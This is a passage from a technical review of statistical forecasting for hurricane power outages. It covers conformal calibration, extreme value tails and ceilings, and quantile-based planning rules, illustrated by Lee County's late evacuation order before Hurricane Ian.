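Tropical coverage stayed below 90% after the correction because the 448 calibration records came from a single season and probably from only a few storms. Many are for neighboring counties, or for the same county six hours later, so they contain far less information than 448 separate cases. Golkar and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the small number of records, but 448 exchangeable records would typically put coverage within about 1.5 percentage points of the target.

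Separate offsets made the intervals 11% wider on average on the logarithmic scale. In the original units, the upper end of a typical interval went from about 7 times the lower end to about 9 times. This widening is modest relative to the improvement. Golkar and colleagues assigned the hazards from storm reports compiled after each event, so they present the result as a diagnosis, not a method that a utility could use.

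They also tried adding the training year to the calibration set. The model's errors were smaller on data it had learned from, so the offset fell from 0.181 to 0.042 and overall coverage fell to 79%. The main result has a milder form of this problem, because they also used 2023 to decide when to stop training. They say the 86% is therefore probably optimistic.

### Calibrating without knowing the hazard

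For hurricanes, the missing label may be the easiest part to fix, because forecasters usually know days ahead that a tropical cyclone is coming. It is harder to predict whether a given county will suffer mainly from wind, flooding or a separate thunderstorm. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, replace the definite label with probabilities, training a classifier to estimate how likely a new case is to belong to each group. They calculate the share of each group's calibration cases that a given offset would cover, average the shares using those probabilities as weights, and choose the offset at which the average reaches the target.

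Suppose the classifier gives a county a 70% chance of a tropical event and a 30% chance of a convective one. An offset of 0.5 covers 84% of past tropical events and 99% of convective ones, a weighted average of 88.5%. An offset of 0.6 covers 87% and 99%, a weighted average of 90.6%, so the method would give an offset close to 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and language models, where it kept coverage near the target while the standard method did not. Nobody appears to have tried it on storm outages. The method assumes that new cases are a mixture of groups already in the calibration data, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for a hurricane stronger than any in the record. *Meteorologically-Informed Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting* (2025) applies a related idea to cyclone intensity, adapting the intervals to the cyclone's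 stage because rapid strengthening is especially hard to forecast.

Another option is to reweight the calibration scores. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recounts that Tibshirani and others proved in 2019 that conformal intervals keep their coverage under covariate shift if each score has the weight w(x) described above. The proof requires the true weights, however, which Coleman and colleagues had difficulty estimating. Barber and others later bounded the loss of coverage when the shift is unknown, but the bound depends on how different the new case is from the calibration cases, which a planner cannot calculate before the storm.

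*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a version of conformal prediction that gives more weight to recent cases. This suits slow changes, such as growing trees or aging power lines, but not hurricanes. A forecaster using it at the start of 2024 would have given the most weight to 2023, when tropical events were few.

### Counting storms instead of counties

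The methods so far treat each county record as a separate case. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, calibrate on groups instead. Their example is children in classrooms, but counties within storms have the same structure. If there are K calibration storms, each storm gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its counties. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to a score of infinity, which stands for the future storm. The offset is the smallest score at which the running total of the weights reaches the desired coverage.

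A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration storms, because the real scores must carry at least 90% of the weight. With exactly nine, the offset is the largest score of any county in any of those storms. Coleman and colleagues had 17 storms, so using nine for calibration would have left eight for training. An 80% interval needs only four calibration storms. With 45 calibration storms, about half of the Connecticut dataset, a 90% interval would have coverage between 90% and about 94%.

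The guarantee is for one county in a new storm, averaged over many storms. Intervals that covered every county in nine storms and no county in a tenth would satisfy a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also requires the storms to be exchangeable, which is doubtful if hurricanes are growing stronger or a utility has replaced its poles.

The method tends to make intervals too wide when there are few storms, because it calibrates at a higher level than the forecaster asked for (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*). With 16 calibration storms, a 90% interval uses the 95.6% quantile of the scores.

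Mallick and colleagues' method uses the first few observations from the new group. It adjusts the forecast with half of them and adds the rest to the calibration set. A utility in Georgia could in principle use the outages from a hurricane that had already crossed Florida. But the method assumes the early observations are a random sample from the group, and the first counties a hurricane hits are on the coast, where the wind is strongest. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulations and on incomes from a US census survey.

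### Updating during the storm

Jiang, Xie and Qiu (2024), in *Spatio-Temporal Conformal Prediction for Power Outage Data*, used live outage reports to adjust the intervals as a storm unfolds. Their data cover the March 2018 winter storms in Massachusetts, Hurricane Michael in Georgia and Hurricane Isaias (2020) in the Carolinas. They trained a model to predict outages from weather and recent outages, then trained a quantile regression forest to predict the size of that model's next error in each area from recent errors there and in neighboring areas.

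The 90% intervals covered 91% to 93% of outcomes, compared with 65% to 84% for the first model alone. A conformal method that used each area's own recent errors but not its neighbors' covered 82% to 89%.

These figures depend heavily on periods without outages. A column labeled "coverage of non-zero outage" shows only 8% to 15% for the new method. Jiang and colleagues describe it as the percentage of days with outages, which cannot be right because the percentage differs between methods applied to the same days. It could be the share of above-zero outcomes that the intervals contained, or the share of all cases that were both above zero and covered. On either reading, most of the successes were cases where nobody lost power.

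The researchers set aside data by date and ensured that the training and calibration periods both included extreme weather, so they did not test the method on an entirely new kind of storm. Because the method needs outage reports as they arrive, it could help a utility move crews during a storm, but not request them days before landfall.

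## How are quantiles predicted beyond the largest events on record?

All the methods described so far estimate quantiles from past outcomes, so they need some outcomes above the quantile they predict. Of 1,000 cases, about 100 lie above the 90th percentile, 10 above the 99th and one above the 99.9th. Predicting a higher quantile from those cases requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events, provides one.

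### Where the pinball loss runs out of data

A forecaster predicts the τ quantile from n cases with no predictors. As the forecast rises from the second-largest outcome toward the largest, each added customer adds 1 − τ to the loss on each of the n − 1 cases below the forecast and subtracts τ on the one case above it. The total loss falls as long as n(1 − τ) is less than 1. Once the forecast passes the largest outcome, the loss rises. With 1,000 cases, the forecast with the lowest loss at every level above 99.9% is the largest outcome on record, so the predicted 99.95th and 99.999th percentiles are identical.

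The size of the largest event on record also depends on chance. In the county example, the true 99.9th percentile is about 408,000 customers, but the largest of 1,000 draws falls below 300,000 in a tenth of samples and above 850,000 in another tenth. In *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, Pasche and Engelke (2022) averaged results over 100 simulated samples of 1,000 cases each and found that quantiles read straight from the data were badly biased above the 99.9% level.

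Adding predictors makes the shortage of data worse, because the forecast then relies only on past cases that resemble the new one. A quantile regression forest cannot predict a value above the largest outcome in its training data, so in the ten-county example every percentile from the 81st upward was 60,000.

Conformal calibration has a similar limit. With n calibration cases, it cannot guarantee coverage above n/(n + 1), as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in their review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. The 448 tropical records that Golkar and colleagues used could support at most a 99.8% interval, and only if the records were exchangeable. Calibrating a 99% interval on whole storms would require at least 99 storms.

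### The generalized Pareto tail

Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974, and Pickands in 1975, that the tails of most familiar distributions look alike far enough out. Take the outcomes above a high threshold u and consider only their excesses, the amounts by which they pass it. As u rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like:

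P(Y > y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with exponent α = 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and a negative ξ means the outcome has an upper limit.

The forecaster places the threshold at a moderate level τ₀, where ordinary methods still work, and estimates σ and ξ from the excesses, usually by choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. The chance of an outcome above y is then 1 − τ₀ times the expression above. Setting this equal to 1 − τ and solving for y gives the quantile:

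Q(τ) = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

Suppose a county's 90th percentile is 46,500 customers, the fitted scale is 40,000 and the shape is 0.5. For the 99th percentile, the ratio in the inner brackets is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and 10^0.5 is 3.162. The quantile is 46,500 + 80,000 × 2.162, or about 219,000 customers.

| Shape ξ | Tail exponent α | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
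| 0 | none (exponential tail) | 139,000 | 231,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 179,000 | 444,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 219,000 | 766,500 |
| 0.77 | 1.3, as for US blackouts | 300,000 | 1,790,000 |

Moving the shape from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the 99th percentile by 22% and the 99.9th by 73%. There are seldom enough data to tell which shape is right. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of cases above the threshold. With 1,000 cases and a threshold at the 90th percentile, k is 100 and the standard error is 0.15, so when the true shape is 0.5, about one sample in 11 gives an estimate of 0.3 or less. The 5,015 county records of Coleman and colleagues would reduce the standard error to about 0.07 if they were independent, but they come from only 17 storms.

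Lowering the threshold gives more excesses to fit, but the generalized Pareto formula fits them less well. In the county example, a generalized Pareto tail matched to the lognormal at the 90th percentile has a shape of about 0.41, and one matched at the 99th has a shape of 0.32. Extrapolating from the 90th percentile puts the 99.9th at about 490,000 customers instead of the lognormal's 408,000. Forecasters cannot choose a threshold by comparing fits, because each threshold leaves a different set of excesses to fit. In practice they look for a range of thresholds over which the estimates stay stable.

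### Letting the tail depend on the predictors

Extreme quantile regression lets the threshold, the scale and sometimes the shape vary with the predictors. Pasche and Engelke do this with a neural network.

1. Fit an ordinary quantile model at a moderate level, such as 80%. Predict this threshold for each training case with a model that has not seen the case.
2. Keep the cases whose outcomes are above their thresholds and record the excesses.
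3. Train a network with two outputs, for the scale and the shape, to make those excesses as probable as possible. Give it the predicted threshold as an additional input.
4. For a new case, put its threshold, scale and shape into the quantile formula.

Other versions replace the network with boosted trees or a random forest. The forest version fits a separate tail for each new case, using the forest's weights to give excesses from similar cases the most influence. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2026) combines forest weights with a related distribution for the largest outcome in each block of data. The method adds a penalty because ordinary maximum likelihood performs poorly in small samples. The penalty assumes that the outcome has finite moments, which is in dispute for the heaviest tails.

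Pasche and Engelke similarly suggest keeping the shape between −0.5 and 0.7 so that training stays stable. They think this range covers almost all practical cases, but the US blackout exponent of 1.3 corresponds to a shape of 0.77, which is outside it. The tail may well be lighter when the forecast is conditioned on good predictors. A forecaster who adopts the limit should still check whether many estimates are at or near it.

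None of these methods handles a storm whose winds exceed any in the data. The tail formula extends the forecast to outcomes beyond the record, but a network still has to supply the scale for 80 m/s gusts, and if the training data end at 60 m/s, its estimate there is arbitrary. Engelke and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and describe a method by Buriticá and Engelke that rescales a predictor and the outcome so that the conditional median becomes nearly a straight line at the extremes. The line can then be extended, but only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

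### Tests of extreme quantile methods

Pasche and Engelke first compared methods on simulated series of 7,000 time steps, where they knew the true quantiles. Their network had the smallest errors for high quantiles. A random forest without a tail formula was already less accurate at the 80% quantile, because it did not capture how each value depended on the previous ones. The simulated outcomes had a light tail, with a true shape parameter of zero, so this experiment provides little evidence about heavy-tailed losses.

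In the same study, Pasche and Engelke forecast floods on the river Aare in Bern one day ahead, using the previous ten days of river flow and rainfall. They trained the network on data from 1930–1958 and tested it on 1958–2014 without updating it. The test period included the flood of August 2005, the largest since measurements began. On the evening before the river first passed its "100-year" level, the network's forecast probability of that happening the next day was about 2.5%, which is 920 times the usual 1 in 36,500.

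Pasche and Engelke suggest issuing a warning whenever the chance of a flood is 100 times the usual one. This rule would have given timely warning of all four episodes above the 100-year level in the test period, with an average of 1.3 warnings a year, or about 73 over the 56 years. The river exceeded the predicted quantiles slightly more often than it should have. This is still the most convincing test of the method on real data, because the test period included a flood larger than any in the training data.

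The evidence from tests on fire risk is weaker. El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi (2025), in *A simulation study comparing statistical approaches for estimating extreme quantile regression*, compared the network with a Bayesian method for jointly extreme predictors and outcomes. In four simulations, the network's root mean squared error was between 0.02 and 1.65, against 341 to 755 for the Bayesian method. But the study predicted the 90th percentile using a threshold also set at the 90th percentile. At that level the quantile formula returns the threshold, so the generalized Pareto part contributed nothing to the predictions.

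They then applied both methods to 427 fire records from the Fez-Meknes region of Morocco, training on 2011–2016 and testing on 2017–2022. The errors were 2.27 fires for the network and 35.55 for the Bayesian method. These errors measure the distance between a high quantile and the number of fires that occurred, but a correct 95th percentile should usually be well above that number. They also seem to compare the network's 95th percentile with the Bayesian method's 99th, and they call the Bayesian method more effective, contrary to their own tables.

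Caron, Noura and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-value forest fire prediction*, predicted five levels of fire severity for French departments, training on 2017–2021 and testing on 2023. One of their training losses, based on an extended generalized Pareto distribution, performed worse than the simpler weighted kappa loss, which penalizes a forecast more the further it is from the true level. The weighted kappa loss improved the overlap between predicted and actual cases at the most extreme levels by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the rarest events remained hard to predict. A tail formula could add little in this design, because the top level has no upper limit and an unprecedented day counts the same as one that barely qualifies.

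None of the three studies covers power outages, so the case for using extreme quantile regression in storm planning rests on mathematical results, simulations and data from one river.

### Outages cannot exceed customers

If the county in the worked example has 400,000 customers, its 99.9th percentile cannot be 444,000 or 766,500. Ordinary outage models make the same kind of error. Arora and Ceferino (2023), in *Probabilistic and machine learning methods for uncertainty quantification in power outage prediction*, refitted the standard types of model to 1,910 cities hit by Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Isaias and tested them on a random fifth of the cities. A negative binomial model, which predicts counts with no upper limit, forecast more outages than there were customers in 76 of the 382 test cities (reported as 19.8%). Forecasts for those cities averaged 5.2 times the number of customers.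 The worst was for Rockleigh, New Jersey, which had 106 customers and a forecast 16 times that number.

The missing upper limit only partly explains the overshooting. The model's seven predictors included population density but not the number of customers, so its inputs did not distinguish a village from a city of the same density. The cities with overshooting predictions were small, with an average population of about 6,000, compared with 30,000 for the rest. Adding the number of customers would probably have removed many of these errors, but it would not have ruled them out.

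The random forest averages outage fractions from its training data, so its forecasts cannot exceed 100% of customers, but they also level off at high winds. Trained on New York and New Jersey alone, it predicted that 58% of customers would lose power at 40 m/s or any higher speed. With Texas and Florida added, the forecast at 75 m/s rose to 76%. In structural models, about 95% of power poles fail at 70 m/s.

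Arora and Ceferino also object that the models' uncertainty varies with wind speed in the wrong way. Almost nobody loses power in a calm and almost everybody does in a catastrophic wind, so intervals should be narrow at both ends. A quantile regression forest gave wide intervals at both ends. Its reported standard deviation of 0.66 at zero wind is impossible, because a fraction cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. That figure results from converting the forest's percentiles as if they followed a normal distribution. The criticism of the wide intervals is fair, but the cause is the data, since every city in the study was in a hurricane and had at least one outage.

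Their remedy appears in *A Quasi-Binomial Regression Model for Hurricane-Induced Power Outages during Early Warning* (Arora and Ceferino, 2023). The model predicts the fraction of customers without power as

μ = e^s / (1 + e^s),

where s is a sum of smooth functions of the predictors. However large s becomes, μ stays below 1. Arora and Ceferino trained it on 2,322 cities in four hurricanes and tested it on Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022.

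| Model | Predicted outages | Error in the total | Typical county error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-binomial | 2.89 million | 7% | 12.3 |
| Random forest | 4.65 million | 50% | 14.9 |
| Negative binomial | 0.74 million | 76% | 28.1 |
| Actual | 3.11 million | | |

The 7% is impressive, but much of the model's advantage over the forest comes from county errors that cancel out in the total. County by county, its error was only about a sixth smaller than the forest's. The test used wind speeds from the historical record of the storm's track, so it leaves out forecast error. Ian's winds were also no stronger than those in the training storms, and the smooth rise toward 100% at higher speeds comes from the formula, not observations.

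The model needs changes before it can give reliable intervals. In the standard quasi-binomial model, the variance of the fraction is φμ(1 − μ)/m, where μ is the expected fraction, m is the number of customers and φ is estimated from the data as 261.5. The variance shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1, as Arora and Ceferino wanted, but it also shrinks as cities grow. At an expected 50%, the standard deviation is 8 percentage points for a city with 10,000 customers and 0.8 for one with a million. Errors of 12 points for whole Florida counties suggest that the uncertainty for large places is far greater.

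A planner can also bound quantiles directly. One way is to cap any forecast at the number of customers, because the quantile of a capped outcome is the capped quantile. A smoother way is to model the log-odds of the fraction of customers without power, ln(y/(1 − y)), and convert the quantiles back. Suppose the county has 400,000 customers and a median of 10,000 outages, and the log-odds follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 1.2 that the logarithm had before.

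| Percentile | Lognormal, no ceiling | Bell curve on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 46,500 | 42,700 |
| 99th | 163,000 | 118,000 |
| 99.9th | 408,000 | 204,000 |

The ceiling barely affects the 90th percentile but halves the 99.9th. Cities where everyone or no one lost power have infinite log-odds, so their outage shares need a small adjustment before the log-odds are calculated.

### A known ceiling and the mean

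A bounded outcome always has a finite mean, so Taleb's argument that some averages do not exist does not, strictly speaking, hold for the number of customers without power. Because that number has a ceiling, a positive shape parameter ξ fitted to outages describes only the range between the threshold and the ceiling. What matters in practice is how far the ceiling lies above ordinary events. The next table gives the average outcome among cases above the 46,500 threshold, again with a scale of 40,000.

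| Shape ξ | No ceiling | Ceiling of 400,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 104,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.5 | 126,500 | 112,000 |
| 1.2 | infinite | 147,000 |

Without the ceiling, the choice of shape determines whether the average exists, but with it, the highest average across the shapes is less than 50% above the lowest. A utility knows how many customers it has, so it can set the ceiling for a single county and is left with moderate uncertainty instead of an unanswerable question about the far tail.

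A ceiling on the outcome helps less when it is remote or unknown. The total number of customers in a large state is so far above the number who lose power in a typical storm that it constrains the average much less. For line outages across a whole system, Ahmad and Dobson had to guess the ceiling. The number of customers does not limit repair costs or the duration of an outage, so forecasts of them still depend on the estimated shape of the tail.

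## Which quantile should an emergency planner prepare for?

A predicted distribution has a quantile for every level, so a planner has to choose one. The choice depends on the losses from preparing for too little and from preparing for too much, and a planner can estimate both before any storm forms.

### Preparation that comes in units

An emergency manager can order any number of generators, repair crews or pallets of water. Suppose that each customer without power whom the county has not prepared for costs U, and that supplies for each customer who turns out not to need them cost S. The manager has prepared for q customers and considers preparing for one more. With probability 1 − F(q), more than q customers lose power and the extra supplies save U. With probability F(q), the supplies go unused and waste S. Preparing for one more customer pays as long as

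U × (1 − F(q)) > S × F(q), which is the same as F(q) < U / (U + S).

A planner minimizes average cost by preparing for the quantile at level U/(U + S), where U is the cost of each unit of shortfall and S is the cost of each unit of surplus. If a unit of shortfall costs nine times as much as a unit of surplus, that is the 90th percentile.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. *Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) gives the same formula for a shop's best order. The planner's cost equals (U + S) times the pinball loss at level U/(U + S), so training a model on that loss also minimizes the planner's cost.

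The table applies the rule to the county example, with invented costs of $9 for each customer left without supplies and $1 for each customer's worth of unused supplies.

| Prepare for | Customers | Average shortfall | Average surplus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10,000 | 13,200 | 2,600 | $121,000 |
| Mean | 20,500 | 9,300 | 9,300 | $93,000 |
| 90th percentile | 46,500 | 4,950 | 30,950 | $75,500 |
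| 99th percentile | 163,000 | 1,000 | 143,600 | $153,000 |

A manager who follows the rule will have supplies left over after nine storms in ten, which doesn't mean the planning was bad. But preparing for the 99th percentile costs even more than preparing for the median. The mean is the 73rd percentile in this county, so it would be the best target if a shortfall cost about 2.6 times as much as a surplus.

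Managers rarely know U precisely, but a rough estimate is good enough. If the true U is $9 and the manager works with $4.50, the plan covers the 82nd percentile. With $18, it covers the 95th. Either mistake raises the expected cost by only about 8%. An unreliable forecast can raise it more. If outcomes exceed the stated 90th percentile a quarter of the time, the manager is preparing for the 75th, and the expected cost is about 19% higher than necessary. Planners who distrust the whole distribution can choose the amount that does best under the worst distribution consistent with a few known facts. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) works out this amount for heavy-tailed demand.

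The rule applies to the combined need of everyone the supplies serve. A state that can move crews between counties should therefore prepare for a quantile of the state total, not for the sum of the counties' quantiles.

### When the mean is the right number

Some costs grow in proportion to the outcome and require no decision in advance. Suppose a state pays counties $10 for every customer who loses power. For 100 counties like the one in the example, the expected bill is $20.5 million. Budgeting for each county's median would cover less than half of that, and budgeting for each county's 90th percentile would set aside more than twice the expected bill.

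The mean is the right basis for this budget if the fund can carry surpluses and deficits from one year to the next, so that an error of $1 million costs about the same in either direction. If the fund cannot borrow, choosing its reserve is again a newsvendor problem. Running out of money in hurricane season is worse than holding too much, so the fund needs a reserve equal to a high quantile of the total bill.

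Means are also the right basis for comparing long-term investments. Burying power lines is worthwhile if it lowers the expected loss over the life of the lines by more than it costs, and planners cannot work that out from a 90th percentile. The expected loss is hard to estimate, though, because the tail is heavy.

### Losses beyond the quantile

Expected shortfall is the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile, so it reflects how severe those outcomes are, which the quantile alone does not. At the 90th percentile of the county example, expected shortfall is 96,000 customers with the lognormal tail and about 202,000 with a power-law tail whose exponent is 1.3.

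Expected shortfall is also linked to the cost of the best plan. If the manager prepares for the quantile at level U/(U + S),

expected cost = S × (expected shortfall at that level − mean).

For the lognormal county this gives $1 × (96,000 − 20,500) = $75,500, as in the table. The power-law tail raises the mean to 31,100 customers and the expected cost to about $171,000. The rule gives a preparation level of 46,500 customers in both cases, which is correct as long as each customer beyond that level costs the same $9. But if the outcome exceeds 46,500, the lognormal county will be short by 49,500 customers on average and the power-law county by 155,000. The manager needs to know this to decide how much help to arrange from other states.

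The cost of each additional customer short often rises as the shortage grows, because a county that runs out of generators for its nursing homes is worse off than one that runs out for its shops. If the first 50,000 customers short cost $9 each and the rest cost $30 each, the best plan covers about 66,500 customers in the lognormal county and about 84,000 in the power-law county, so the shape of the tail now changes the decision.

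Expected shortfall is an average of the most extreme cases, so it takes even more data to estimate than the mean.

### Yes-or-no decisions

An official cannot order nine-tenths of an evacuation for a single zone. Suppose that protecting people costs C, whether or not the storm comes, and avoids a loss of L if it does. With a probability p of a dangerous storm, the expected loss without protection is pL, so protection pays when

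pL > C, or p > C/L.

The right-hand side, C/L, is the cost-loss ratio. Regnier and Harr start from this rule in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, a study of hurricane preparations.

A planner should act when the chance that an outcome exceeds a threshold T is greater than C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it avoids. This is true exactly when the quantile at level 1 − C/L is above T, so the planner can check that quantile instead. Suppose a county should open emergency medical shelters if more than 30,000 customers will lose power, and that opening them costs $100,000 and avoids a loss of $1 million. The cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so the manager checks the 90th percentile. It is 46,500, which is above the threshold, so the county should open the shelters. The chance of more than 30,000 outages is 18%, which is also above the 10% ratio. The median and the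 mean are both below 30,000, so a manager who used either would keep the shelters closed.

Lee County in southwest Florida has a rule of this kind. According to CNN (2022), its emergency plan states that a 10% chance of six feet or more of water "would indicate the need" to evacuate the most vulnerable areas. This means people should leave when the 90th percentile of the forecast water level reaches six feet. The rule implies that evacuating those areas costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid.

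As Hurricane Ian approached in 2022, the forecast met this condition long before Lee County, Florida, acted. Three days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center predicted a storm surge of 4 to 7 feet along the county's coast, according to GBH's *Florida officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Lee County* (2022). That night, parts of Fort Myers Beach had a 40% chance of a six-foot surge, according to *The New York Times*, as cited in Gizmodo's *Late Evacuation Orders in Lee County*. The county issued its first mandatory evacuation order a day and a half later, on Tuesday, September 27.

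The county manager, Roger Desjarlais, told reporters that officials had considered an order on Monday, but "given the uncertainty of the path, the timing just wasn't right" (WUSF's *Did Lee County's 'Just-in-Time' evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022)). Uncertainty about the path is a poor reason to ignore a 40% probability, because the probability already accounts for that uncertainty. County officials also blamed a late change in the surge forecast. Lee County (2022) announced on Tuesday that the prediction had risen from 4–7 feet to 5–10 feet, but the lower forecast was already enough to trigger the rule. Lee County recorded 54 of the more than 100 deaths in Florida confirmed by late October, and no other county recorded more than seven. Because the storm also came ashore there, we can't tell from these counts how many people an earlier order would have saved.

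### Putting a price on lives

L is the hardest number to supply because an evacuation mainly saves lives. *Optimal Evacuation-Decisions* describes the decision as a cost-benefit analysis in which the lives that could be saved play the primary role, but officials may be unwilling to put a price on them. They can instead choose the probability at which they would evacuate and calculate the L it implies. If an evacuation costs $50 million and an official would order it at a 10% chance of a dangerous surge, the official is valuing the avoided loss at $500 million or more. If the evacuation would save about 100 lives in a direct hit, that is $5 million per life, before counting any other benefit. An official who finds that figure too low should order the evacuation at a lower probability.

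Property losses allow a rough estimate of the cost-loss ratio. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. When forecasters underestimated a county's wind speed by 10 m/s, its damage was $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast, and federal spending on recovery was $20 million higher. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties with weaker forecasts. If that $36 million had bought all the protection needed to prevent the extra $240 million, the cost-loss ratio would be 0.15, and a planner would check the 85th percentile. This is a rough guide because households and businesses also pay for protection, and the two comparisons involve different changes in the forecast.

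### The cost of false alarms

A low threshold produces many false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates the false alarm rate using a model of storm motion based on historical tracks. In this model, if officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and more than 90% in some places.

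False-alarm rates this high can result from sound decisions, given the costs. If 76% of evacuations are false alarms, about one in four precedes a strike, and the policy pays for itself if an evacuation before a strike avoids losses of at least 4.2 times the average cost of an evacuation. If 90% are false alarms, it must avoid losses of at least ten times that cost. An official with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should order any evacuation with more than a 10% chance of being needed, so most of the orders may well prove unnecessary.

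Lee County changed its policy in 2010 to avoid such evacuations. WUSF reports that under the earlier "Just-in-Case" protocol, the county always planned for a hurricane one category stronger than forecast. This was a crude way to plan for a high quantile, since it added the same margin whether the forecast was nearly certain or highly uncertain. Under the "Just-in-Time" protocol that replaced it, the county ordered people out only as the wind and surge forecasts required.

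The concern behind the change was reasonable. Daniel Noah, a National Weather Service meteorologist, estimated that six million people evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017 and that 1.2 million of them did not need to. Florida's emergency management director put the excess at more than two million. Mass evacuations can also be dangerous. *Hurricanes Routinely Threaten the Texas Coast* (Bruess, 2026) describes the 2005 evacuation of Southeast Texas as one of the worst-executed in American history.

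False alarms may also make people less willing to leave the next time. Suppose that each one costs K in lost trust, in addition to the cost C of the evacuation. Acting then costs C + (1 − p)K on average, and evacuation pays when

p > (C + K) / (L + K).

With C = 1, L = 10 and K = 1, the harm from lost trust after a false alarm equals the expense of evacuating, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. Trust therefore justifies a higher threshold, but a 40% chance is still far above it. Calvo (2026), in *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?*, describes a model by the statistician Sneh Gulati and the meteorologist Buck Sampson that includes evacuations, injuries (at an average of $133,066 each) and the long-term effects of losing public trust. They estimated that forecasts save from about $200,000 per storm at small military bases to more than $70 million at large ones.

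### How early to give the order

An evacuation order also has to come early enough, so the planner needs a low quantile of the storm's arrival time. Suppose a zone takes 36 hours to clear, and the forecast arrival time of dangerous winds is normally distributed with a mean of 60 hours and a standard deviation of 10 hours. An official who plans for the mean will give the order 24 hours from now, and in half of such cases the winds will arrive before the evacuation is complete.

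Suppose each hour the evacuation finishes late causes a loss of U, and each hour it finishes early causes a loss of S. Delaying the order by an hour adds a loss of U if the storm arrives before the zone is clear and avoids a loss of S if it arrives afterwards. The best time for the evacuation to finish is therefore the quantile of the arrival time at level S/(U + S). With U = 9 and S = 1, that is the 10th percentile, or 47 hours from now, so the order should go out in 11 hours. This calculation assumes that every late hour causes the same loss, but the loss jumps when the water reaches people in their cars, which is a reason to give the order even earlier.

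People also do not leave immediately. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) uses an 18-hour delay between an order and large-scale movement, based on earlier studies. If the 36-hour clearance time leaves out this delay, the zone needs 54 hours and the order in the example is already seven hours late.

Such a delay left Lee County less time to evacuate than planners had estimated it needed. According to WUSF, a 2020 study by the regional planning council found that Zone A, the most exposed part of the county, would take 36 hours to clear. The county gave its order at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 32 hours before Ian came ashore at about 3:05 p.m. on Wednesday. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* (2026) also gives the figure of 32 hours.

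Landfall is the wrong deadline, however, because roads become dangerous earlier. On Tuesday evening the county told residents to be in shelter by 8 p.m., and at 10:41 the next morning it warned that going outside was no longer safe. Residents had about 13 hours to evacuate if the first warning marks the deadline, or 28 if the second does. To give them 36 hours, the county would have had to issue the order on Monday, after the forecast had already met its 10% rule. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* finds that most evacuees went only a short distance inland, and attributes this partly to the late order.

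Georgakakos (2026), in *Incorporating Forecast and Public Response Uncertainty in Agency Timing Decisions*, simulates the same choice with uncertainty about both the forecast and the public's response. As a likely flood approaches, an agency that plans for a high percentile of its decision function should issue its evacuation statement sooner than one that plans for the expected value. These initial results come from a conference abstract, but they agree with the simple rule above.

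### The value of waiting

Forecasts improve as a storm approaches, so giving the order early means relying on a less accurate one. A narrower distribution reduces both shortfalls and waste. If a better forecast cut the log standard deviation in the county example from 1.2 to 0.8 without changing the mean, the expected cost of the best plan would fall from $75,500 to $44,200. Nationally, Molina and Rudik estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 have reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. In a later version of the paper, they estimate a 23% reduction.

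The simple cost-loss rule does not account for future forecasts. Suppose a strike has a 30% probability and would cause a $10 million loss without preparation. Preparing costs $2 million now, or $3 million if the official waits 12 hours and has to rush. The cost-loss ratio is 0.2, below the 30% probability, so under the simple rule the official should prepare now.

Whether to prepare now or wait depends on how much the forecast will improve as well as on today's probability. If the next forecast is equally likely to put the chance at 60% or at zero, waiting is better. Half the time the official will pay $3 million to prepare, and half the time nothing, for an average of $1.5 million. But if the next forecast will still be 30%, preparing then will cost $3 million and doing nothing will cost $3 million on average, so the official should spend the $2 million now.

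Regnier and Harr build this into the rule by subtracting the value of waiting:

prepare if C < pL − value of waiting.

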